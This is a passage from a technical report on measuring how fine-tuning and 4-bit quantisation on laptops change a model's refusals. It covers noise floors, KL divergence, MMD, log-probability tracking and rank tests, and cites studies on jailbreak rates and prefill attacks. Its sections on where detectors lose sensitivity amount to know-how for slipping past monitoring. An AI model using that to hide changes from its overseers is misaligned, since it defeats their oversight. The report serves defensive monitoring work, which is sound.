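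A fine-tuned model can seem less safe when it has only become less able to answer questions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49%. The model had learned to reply with a single letter, even to questions about committing a crime. Llama Guard, the model they used as a judge, marked many of those meaningless letters as unsafe. A model fine-tuned on forms or spreadsheets on a laptop could produce the same false alarm, so someone should read a sample of its answers before concluding that it has become dangerous.

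*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares the safety of several medical models, fine-tuned by other developers, with that of their base models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training process itself increases harmful compliance. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was safer than before fine-tuning. So "fine-tuning as such" is a slightly misleading name for the 8 points in the example, because most of them would come from learning text that differs from what the model would have written, and few from rounding, adapters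 or the mechanics of training.

Researchers don't agree on why this harms refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites other explanations, such as safety training mainly shaping the first few tokens of an answer or depending on a small part of the weights. The company can't yet use any of these explanations to predict the loss on a particular laptop. A middle step of 8 points is well within the range researchers have measured, but so are zero and 40, so the company would have to measure its own loss.

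### A control for private documents

Kaplan could build a close control because his medical data included both a correct and a harmful answer to each of 6,000 questions. For financial advice he had only the risky answers, so he used another model to write prudent ones of similar length and tone. He acknowledges that differences in style may remain.

Nobody has marked which of a lawyer's documents might do harm, and it isn't clear what a benign version of the same contracts would be, so the company could train its controls on public legal documents instead. It could match the number of examples, their length and format, the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Because this involves no private data, the company could train the controls centrally. Five subject areas with five seeds each would take 25 runs for each release of the base model, which is few compared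 with the 2,000 runs that the laptops do every week. If the laptops continue training the same adapter from week to week, the controls must continue too, so that an adapter in its thirtieth week is compared with a control that has also had 30 weeks of training.

How well this works depends on the choice of public data. As an illustration, we can apply the losses that Seth and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B to the example. A maths control would fall from 88% to 85.2%, so about 15 points of the user's drop to 70% would be attributed to the user's documents. A Dolly control would fall to 48.1%, which would make it look as though the documents had protected the model. A legal control for the lawyers and a code control for the programmers would be more defensible, and the company should report the range across several controls instead of a single figure.

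The random seed also affects the result. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, models trained identically except for the seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. That 9-point spread is nearly as large as the 10 points that the example attributes to content, so comparing one control run with one user's run isn't enough to show that content caused the difference.

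The experiment with self-generated answers suggests a control that could run entirely on the laptop. The untouched copy would receive the opening of each document and write its own continuation, and the laptop would train a second adapter on those continuations. The subjects would stay roughly the same, but the user's own wording and facts would drop out. This is an extrapolation, since Fraser and colleagues worked with questions and answers, not documents. Because the control leaves out everything new in the documents, wanted or not, it isolates the effect of the training process and can't show what training on ordinary legal text would have done.

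Kaplan recommends training twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, while keeping the amount of data and the settings the same. This works well once a particular part of the data is under suspicion. If the model on a security analyst's laptop has stopped refusing requests for phishing emails, the company can replace the folder of phishing samples with the same amount of ordinary text, retrain and test again. A recovery in the refusal rate to around 80% would suggest that the folder caused the change. Public controls seem good enough for deciding which laptops to investigate, but a finding about one person's documents should be based on this kind of test, repeated with more than one seed.

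### When the production model changes

All of these comparisons become harder when the company updates its production model. Suppose the new release refuses 94% of the harmful requests instead of 90%. The laptop's gap grows from 20 to 24 points, even though nothing on the laptop has changed. If the new release refuses only 82%, the gap shrinks to 12 points and the laptop appears to have improved.

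The company can avoid this confusion by keeping the old release with its settings and testing both releases on the same requests before the changeover. It can then measure the difference between the releases separately: 94 − 70 = (94 − 90) + (90 − 70). Until a laptop installs the new base model, its proper reference is the release its adapter was trained from. With three base releases in use at once, as in the earlier example, the company needs three sets of references.

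After a laptop installs the new base, it needs a new untouched copy and new controls. It can't reuse the old controls, because the models in the experiments by Seth and colleagues responded so differently to the same data. A monitor based on internal activations may also need recalibration when the starting model or the training method changes, as Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

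A company that compares each release only with its predecessor can repeat the weekly-reference mistake on a larger scale. If the refusal rate fell 2 points in each of five releases, every release would pass a 3-point tolerance, but the total drop would be 10 points. The company could prevent this by also testing each release against the written standard and the first approved baseline.

None of this is fully possible when a vendor controls the model. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A model built into an operating system poses the same problem, because the company may be unable to run the old version after an update. The company can save the old model's answers to its test prompts, along with the settings that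 produced them, and use them as a reference for those prompts, but it can no longer find out how the old model would have answered a new one.

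## How much do copies of the same model differ before any fine-tuning?

In the invented comparison, the production model refused 90% of the harmful requests and the untouched 4-bit copy on the laptop refused 88%. Rounding the weights may have caused some or all of this 2-point gap. The laptop also runs different software on a different chip, and it may put different markers around the user's question or choose tokens by different rules. The company can correct some of these differences, but others are unavoidable on a laptop. It needs to know how much they affect the model's behaviour before it can attribute a change to fine-tuning on a user's documents.

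### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Computers round after every operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts this as (a + b) + c ≠ a + (b + c). For example, a chip that keeps four significant digits might calculate the model's score for the word "may" by adding 10.00 and four contributions of 0.004. If it starts with 10.00 and adds the contributions one at a time, 10.004 rounds back to 10.00 each time. If it adds the four contributions first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 10.016 rounds to 10.02.

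Now suppose the word "cannot" scores 10.01. The model then picks "cannot" under the first order of addition and "may" under the second. A gap of 0.01 between two candidates means their probabilities are almost equal, at about 50.2% and 49.8%. But the model computes every later token from the text so far, so the answers diverge from that word on. A lawyer might read on one laptop that the tenant may leave early by giving two months' notice, and on another that the tenant cannot leave early without the landlord's consent. More often the nearly tied words are something like "but" and "however", and both answers mean the same.

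Quantisation has the same effect with larger errors. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models it for systems that judge which of two answers is better. If m is the gap between the two options' scores and the rounding error is random with standard deviation σ, the choice flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one σ flips 16% of the time, a gap of two σ 2.3%, and a gap of three σ 0.1%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89% of all flips had gaps below two σ.

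### Sampling, batching and caches

The company can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, or make the random draws repeat by fixing the seed. Numerical differences remain under both settings because they change the scores the runtime chooses from.

On servers, batching is a major cause of these differences. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, add numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the batch. A customer's answer can therefore depend on which other requests arrived at the same moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced 80 different answers.

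A laptop with one user normally processes one prompt at a time, which removes this cause. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) put 2,400 questions to two models in llama.cpp on a small desktop machine, then restarted the program and asked again. Every probability was identical. When they used vLLM, a runtime for servers, with 16 requests in progress at once, restarts changed between 0 and 22 of the 2,400 answers, depending on the model and number format. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) regenerated 100 replies from each of two small chat models and got the same tokens every time.

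An important exception on laptops is the prompt cache. To save time, a runtime stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. Reusing them changes how the runtime divides up the prompt, which changes the order of additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs with and without this cache for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp. The runs diverged in 36% of test episodes with 16-bit weights and in 75% with Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that Kurt used to shrink Llama 3.1 8B. So the same question can get a different answer on the same laptop depending on what the user asked before it.

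In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured repeatability by sending each prompt up to 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, an API service, and to a self-hosted Llama 3.1 8B. The score was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At temperature 0, it averaged 0.240 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.093 for Llama. Over 30 runs, that is about seven different wordings per prompt for gpt-4o-mini and three for Llama. Thirty identical answers would still score 0.033, so Llama's score doesn't mean that 9% of its runs deviated. At temperature 0.7, both models scored 0.987 because almost every answer was different.

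Nicholson calls this variation drift, but no weights changed, so it is a noise floor as this report uses the term. The Llama model also ran in vLLM on a data-centre processor, so its results are weak evidence about laptops. It isn't obvious why Llama gave more than one answer when prompts ran one at a time with fixed seeds, but vLLM's prompt cache may be the reason.

### Templates, default settings and chips

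Some of the largest differences between copies come from settings that nobody chose. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit weights in several runtimes on one type of graphics processor, at temperature 0 and one prompt at a time. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.2% of the GSM8K maths problems in both the reference software and llama.cpp, but 74.3% in Ollama, a popular program for running local models. Most of the gap arose because Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the finished prompt. Removing that single token raised the score by 8.3 points.

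Ollama also lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, with a default penalty of 1.1. With the penalty turned off, Llama gained 1.7 points and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 11.7. The reasoning model probably gained more because written-out reasoning has to repeat numbers and terms. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also varied by 8.9 points between runtimes.

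The markers are part of the chat template, which shows the model where the user's message ends and its answer begins. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warns that using a different format from the one in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". A duplicated marker is hard to spot because the prompt looks almost the same once the software turns it back into text, as Raschka points out in *why prompt templates matter*. The company should therefore compare the token numbers that reach the model on the laptop and on the server. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token numbers for this reason, and also set a fixed date in Llama 3.2's template so that the prompt would be the same in every run.

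Even with identical prompts and settings, the arithmetic differs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates variation between graphics processors. However, 32-bit weights for the example's model would need about 32 GB, far more than most laptops can spare.

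There is less evidence from a range of consumer chips. *MLVC* (2026) ran a small video compression network on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, and no two graphics processors or AI chips gave identical outputs. The outputs of language models probably vary across chips too. According to *Mobile AI is different*, the runtime on a phone often generates code for that phone's chip, so two phones with the same model file may run different programs.

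The company can at least make sure that every laptop has the same weights by quantising the model once and copying the file to all 2,000 machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that llama.cpp's quantisation, run with default settings on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux PC, produced different files on the two machines for three of the four formats.

### Flips

A 4-bit copy of a model can score almost the same as the original on a test while giving different answers to many of the questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. In Llama 2 and Yi models, most quantisation methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

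Dutta and colleagues found that models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. This helps explain why changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel out, even though a random disturbance might be expected to spoil more right answers than it corrects. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on a knowledge test and 5.0% of its right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which roughly made up for the losses.

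Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same pattern in two newer models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 31,275 public questions. Q8_0 is llama.cpp's 8-bit format.

| Model and format | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
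| 27B, Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |

The 4-bit version of the 27B model got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but its total number of right answers fell by only 6 because other answers changed from wrong to right. The 9B model, which is closer to the one on the laptops, changed 3.5% of its answers at 4 bits. A few of these changes come from the runtime, since moving the 9B model to llama.cpp without quantising it changed 67 answers. Most of the 4-bit changes were on questions where the original was unsure. Questions where it gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16% of the set but 90% of the changes.

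Both models choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible requests of a bank customer. When a model writes free text instead, its wording changes far more often than its substance. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three chat models, and only 7% to 35% of their replies to harmful requests matched the originals token for token. For the laptops, the company should count changes in substance, such as whether the model refuses, because at 4 bits all but the shortest answers will nearly always differ somewhere in their wording.

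Rebuilding a quantised file can also change a model's answers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image and text classifiers with four on-device toolkits. Some conversion recipes use sample inputs to decide how to round. Two 8-bit builds of one image model, made with the same recipe but different samples, disagreed on 3.4% of images, nearly as often as either disagreed with the original. If the company's recipe uses sample text, a rebuilt 4-bit file needs its own baseline.

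### Can quantisation weaken refusals?

Quantization can make a model less safe even when the quality of its answers holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, measured quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model whose accuracy on medical questions held up best at 4 bits also lost the most safety.

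In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with AWQ lowered its share of safe answers from 83.3% to 80.6%. This 2.7-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points.

Kaya offers the best explanation so far for such mixed results. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance didn't reflect better judgement. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, but its 4-bit copy produced harmful content 24.2% of the time when given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, compared with 18.0% for the original.

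Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. These moved the rates up or down, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The change in refusals therefore depends on the specific rounding error in each file, and the number of bits doesn't predict it.

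Q4_K_M produced no shift in either of Kaya's two models. Across Kadadekar's six, it changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, but one of the six failed his wider checks. Neither study included a model as large as 8 billion parameters. The company has to test its own file, but only once, because every laptop uses the same one.

### Setting a noise floor

A null test compares a model with itself, so any difference comes from chance or from the equipment. The company first fixes the model file, the runtime version, the token numbers of the prompts and the sampling settings. It sets the temperature to 0 and turns off the prompt cache. It then runs the untouched copy twice on one laptop with a restart in between, repeats this on every type of laptop, and compares the types with each other. With 500 prompts and four types of laptop, the results might look like this (the figures are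 invented):

| Comparison of untouched models | Prompts with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Same laptop, before and after a restart | 0 |
| Two laptops of the same type | 0 |
| Two different types, largest of six pairs | 9 |
| Laptop copy and production model | 31 |

A label here is a judgement such as "refused" or "complied". If the first row isn't zero, the company should look for a setting it forgot to fix. One repeat isn't enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same 4-bit model three times in vLLM, 4 answers differed between one pair of runs and 22 differed between each of the other two pairs. Even with zero changes in 500 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

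The runtime may use different kernels when an adapter is attached, so the company should repeat the test with an untrained adapter attached. An untrained adapter adds nothing to the weights, so any change must come from the software. This suggestion follows from how LoRA works, and none of these studies tested it.

Quantisation causes most of the 31 changes in the last row. These changes should stay the same from week to week, but the company can't simply subtract them from a later result. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the effects of changing the runtime and changing the format can cancel out on some questions and add up on others. This is another reason to use the untouched copy on the same laptop as the reference, since that comparison shows no changes before fine-tuning.

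If a laptop can't run both models, the company has to compare the laptop's answers with saved ones from another machine, and the threshold must allow for differences in hardware. Karvonen and colleagues, who check whether API services really run the model they advertise, pool the results from every configuration they accept and flag whatever falls outside the pooled range. Pooling makes the test less sensitive. With one Qwen model, normal differences between two graphics processors made a small change in temperature harder to detect. A separate threshold for each type of laptop avoids some of this loss of sensitivity.

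The threshold also depends on the number of laptops. If an unchanged model exceeds it 1% of the time, 2,000 laptops will produce about 20 false alarms a week. To reduce this to about two, the company needs a threshold that only one null test in a thousand exceeds, and six pairs of laptops are too few to estimate it. But every laptop starts with an untouched copy, so the company can have each one answer the test prompts before its first weekly run. It can then set the threshold just below the two highest of the 2,000 null results.

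With ordinary sampling, the baseline difference between copies of the same model is much higher. In a test of 500 requests, this variation could easily hide the 2-point loss from conversion.

Almost any trained adapter will exceed a floor of zero, so the company also needs to know how many labels a harmless disturbance changes. Kaya tested this with 8-bit copies. The label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points, which was within the noise. If a weekly run changes 30 labels out of 500, with 15 in each direction, slightly different rounding could have had the same effect. A split of 24 to 6 is more worrying, since chance would produce one at least that uneven only about once in 700 tests. Across 2,000 laptops, though, chance would still produce about three such splits a week.

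The choice of prompts also affects sensitivity. Rane tested converted image models on the 200 inputs where the original model was least confident. These inputs revealed at least one changed decision in all 40 models that altered 0.5% or more of their decisions, while 200 random inputs did so in 95% of those models. On the laptops, prompts chosen this way would give early warning of a change, but they would overstate how often users notice one.

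The company should repeat the null tests after every update to the runtime or a graphics driver, starting with one laptop of each type. If the untouched copy's answers change after an update, the adapters can't be the cause.

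## Which statistics show that a model's outputs have changed?

In the null tests, the invented company counted how many answers changed their label from "refused" to "complied" or back. This requires judging every answer, and it misses any change too small to flip a label. Several other statistics compare the models' probabilities, or the tokens they produce, without considering what the answers mean. Researchers developed most of them for API customers who suspect that the provider has quietly changed the model. The company can see much more than such a customer, but its results will be harder to interpret because it already knows that its models have changed.

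### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let P be the untouched copy's distribution over the next token and Q the fine-tuned model's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. The total is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that fine-tuning changes their probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10):

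0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.029 nats. The direction of the comparison matters more when one model does something the other almost never does. If the untouched copy complies with a harmful request with probability 0.001 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.10, KL(P‖Q) is 0.10 nats but KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. A company that worries mainly about new behaviours should therefore use KL(Q‖P), which weights each token by the fine-tuned model's probabilities.

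To compare whole answers, the company takes a text written by one of the models and has both models compute their probabilities at each position. A laptop can do this with a single set of weights by running the text once with the adapter attached and once without it. This is much faster than generating new text because the runtime can process many tokens at once. Using the server's model as the reference is more awkward because, for 500 answers of 200 tokens, the probabilities of all 128,256 tokens at every position would take up about 26 GB at 16 bits each.

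The usual summary is the average divergence per token, which can hide the change that the company cares about most. Suppose the untouched copy refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.12, and the first token determines whether the answer will be a refusal. The divergence at that token is about 2 nats. The two models largely agree on the later tokens, because nearly any model will continue with a refusal once the answer begins with "I can't". If the other 199 tokens add nothing, the average for the answer is 2/200 = 0.01 nats.

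An adapter that has only learned a house style, and shifts every token as much as in the three-token example, averages 0.027 nats, nearly three times as high as in the previous case. The milder loss of refusals from the earlier sections, where the probability of a refusal fell from 0.98 to 0.90, comes to 0.05 nats at the first token and about 0.0003 nats on average, which is too small to notice in a weekly chart.

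Reporting the divergence at the first token separately, along with the largest divergence at any position, avoids this dilution. But a large value at one token still isn't a sign of harm, because an engineer's model may diverge just as sharply when it begins a part number that the original model had never seen.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

KL divergence requires the models' output probabilities, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can work from text alone. To use MMD, the tester collects several answers to each prompt from both models. If the models are the same, two answers from one model should on average be no more alike than one answer from each. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this comparison to test whether an API service runs the model it advertises.

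With N answers p₁ … p_N from one model and N answers q₁ … q_N from the other, their estimate is

MMD = [Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(qᵢ, qⱼ)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σᵢⱼ k(pᵢ, qⱼ) / N²

The function k, called the kernel, scores how similar two answers are, and it counts only pairs that answer the same prompt. Gao and colleagues mainly used a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where the two answers have the same token. Suppose the score is the fraction of positions that match, so identical answers score 1. If two of the server's answers to a prompt match at 24% of positions on average, two of the laptop's at 26%, and one from each at 23.5%, the MMD for that prompt is 0.24 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.235 = 0.03.

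Whether a value of 0.03 could be due to chance depends on the number of answers and how much they vary, so the tester runs a permutation test. The tester pools the answers from both models, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD, repeating the split and calculation perhaps a thousand times. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The test needs no formula for how answers vary and no extra answers from the reference model.

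In the main experiments, each test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten 50-token answers to each. The median power was 77.4%, so the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. A laptop could generate the 12,500 tokens in about four minutes at the 52 tokens per second that Google reports for a smaller model.

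The models varied widely around the median. At 4 bits, the test always distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from its full-precision original, but it distinguished Gemma 2 9B only 12% of the time, against a false-alarm rate of 6%. The laptops used a different format, but the Llama result suggests that a comparison with the server could flag a difference on the first day, before any fine-tuning, so the untouched copy is again the better reference.

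Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, and 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. One of the paper's authors co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that the company did not see the results before publication.

The experiment most similar to laptop fine-tuning trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test already detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, so fine-tuning on one subject had changed the model's answers on another. The experiment used full fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a small adapter.

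With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "Yes, legal" half the time and "No, illegal" the other half, and after fine-tuning it answers "Yes, illegal" and "No, legal" equally often. Every answer now contradicts itself, but the MMD is zero because each word is as frequent in its position as before. The MMD can also exaggerate a small change. If a model starts opening its answers with "Certainly", all the later words shift by at least one position, so answers that are otherwise identical no longer match.

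Other kernels avoid the first problem. A kernel that compares all substrings of two answers can in principle detect any difference between two models, but it is slow to compute and had less power with the few samples in these tests.

### Log-probability tracking

For a tester who can read log probabilities, a single token may be enough. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat the request ten times on each occasion, because the values from an API service fluctuate with the other requests in the batch. For each candidate token i they average the log probability before (aᵢ) and after (bᵢ), and the statistic is the mean absolute difference over the n tokens:

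S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If two tokens averaged −0.40 and −1.60 in March and −0.45 and −1.50 in April, S would be (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. Services return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so when a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest value in that response. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The letter "x" works as a prompt even though it is unrelated to refusals or leases, because training usually changes weights throughout the model, including weights that affect the answer to "x". Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

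Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to compare methods on small changes. It has 58 altered versions of each of five models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Some versions were fine-tuned on ordinary chat conversations, either fully or with LoRA, for 1 to 512 steps of one example each. Others have random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method's statistic is higher when the original model is compared with an altered model than when it is compared with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs below are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

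| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens read and written per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so there is only modest evidence that log probabilities are more accurate on the whole benchmark. Log probabilities are clearly much cheaper, and in the full fine-tuning experiments they could detect a single training step.

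LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method, which looks like a problem for monitoring models fine-tuned on laptops. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 steps moved them 250 times less. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's low rank, since a rank-8 approximation of an update is smaller than the update itself unless the update already has rank 8 or lower.

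The learning rate is probably another reason. TinyChange trained its adapters at one millionth, the same rate it used for full fine-tuning, but people commonly train LoRA adapters at around a hundred times that rate or more. The matrix B starts at zero, so a few steps at such a low rate leave the product BA extremely small. A weekly run that teaches a model someone's part numbers must change it far more. The laptops' adapters are therefore probably much easier to detect than those in TinyChange, though nobody seems to have tested this on a laptop.

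A laptop is also a better place to take the measurement. In the tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, llama.cpp gave identical probabilities after a restart, so the company wouldn't need ten repetitions or a permutation test. With the runtime and settings fixed, any difference in the log probabilities would mean something has changed. The company can also read all 128,256 values instead of 20.

But S does not identify the cause of a change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API services every hour for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. A new model, system prompt or graphics driver could have caused such a shift. Two providers replied to their questions, but both declined to give details.

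### Border inputs

Many services return no log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reach almost the same sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs. These are prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the answer are equally or almost equally likely.

Their method follows from a theorem about low temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is: the runtime divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. The theorem concerns a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the effect of a small change in the weights with the randomness of sampling. For two candidate tokens, its square reduces to

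SNR² = p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

Here T is the temperature, p is the probability of one of the two tokens at that temperature, and δ is how much the change in the weights moves the gap between their scores. Lowering T makes the factor (δ/T)² larger. If one token has a clear lead, however, its probability approaches 1 and p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, so the whole expression goes to zero. If the tokens tie, p stays at one half and the expression grows without limit. The table shows how often the leading token appears before and after a change that widens its lead by 0.01.

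| Lead before the change | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a tie) | 50% → 50.25% | 50% → 99.995% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% → 73.3% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 50.25%. At temperature 0.001, a handful is enough if the tester uses the right prompt; otherwise, the tester would learn nothing from any number of answers.

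Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending very short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They record 50 reference answers for each prompt and draw three more when they later check the model. In principle, a token that appears in only one of the two sets indicates a change. But even if the model is unchanged, three draws from a two-way tie will all give the same token a quarter of the time. In practice, they therefore use five prompts and raise an alarm only when the average shift in token frequencies is large enough.

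On the study's extended version of TinyChange, this method achieved an AUC of 0.87 after one step of full fine-tuning. The study also followed 53 API services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one.

The method may not work on a laptop. Scores are real numbers, so an exact tie should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observed to rounding and to variation between identical requests on a busy server, and they simulated traffic in their laboratory tests. A laptop that handles one prompt at a time has no such traffic, and at temperature 0 it will give the same first token three times out of three. This holds even if two scores are exactly equal, because the software breaks ties by a fixed rule. The published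 search would then find no border inputs. Even among API services, it failed on 29 of 131, including two that hid the first token.

The underlying idea still works, since the company can read the scores. It could run a few thousand short prompts through the untouched copy and keep a hundred whose top two scores for the first token differ by less than 0.01. A change that moves these gaps at random, and by much more than 0.01, would flip the first token on about half of the prompts, so a single draw from each would be enough to show it. But there is little reason to do this on the company's own laptops, because anyone who can read the scores can compare them directly.

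Border inputs would be more useful for a model that is built into the operating system and returns only text. If the interface lets an app set the temperature, the tester could search at a low temperature above 0, where ordinary random sampling reveals near-ties. In the tests on API services, a higher temperature revealed more border inputs, but they were less sensitive to changes.

### Rank tests and API-TAIL

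MMD needs several answers per prompt from each model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one from the model under test and draws the rest from the reference model. It scores each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the reference model's list of likely tokens. Of five candidate scores, this one best separated the models compared.

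If the reference model writes 100 answers to a prompt and the laptop's answer scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. Over many prompts, the ranks from an unchanged model should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. Zhu and colleagues report that this method had more power than MMD in every setting they tried, including models fine-tuned on instruction data.

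This division of labour would suit the laptops, because the server could generate the 100 reference answers and each laptop would generate only one per prompt. But the reference would have to be a 4-bit copy running on the server, and the threshold would have to allow for the difference in hardware. The laptop would also have to send its answers to the server for scoring, and a badly fine-tuned model might include passages from the user's documents in those answers.

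All of these tests assume that the two models run under the same settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties and system prompts. Their method finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look most typical of the claimed model. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the count with a threshold that allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The researchers ran 16 tests, in each of which a different model answered a tenth of the 200 requests. In 13 of these tests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. When the researchers recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same configurations, both had zero power.

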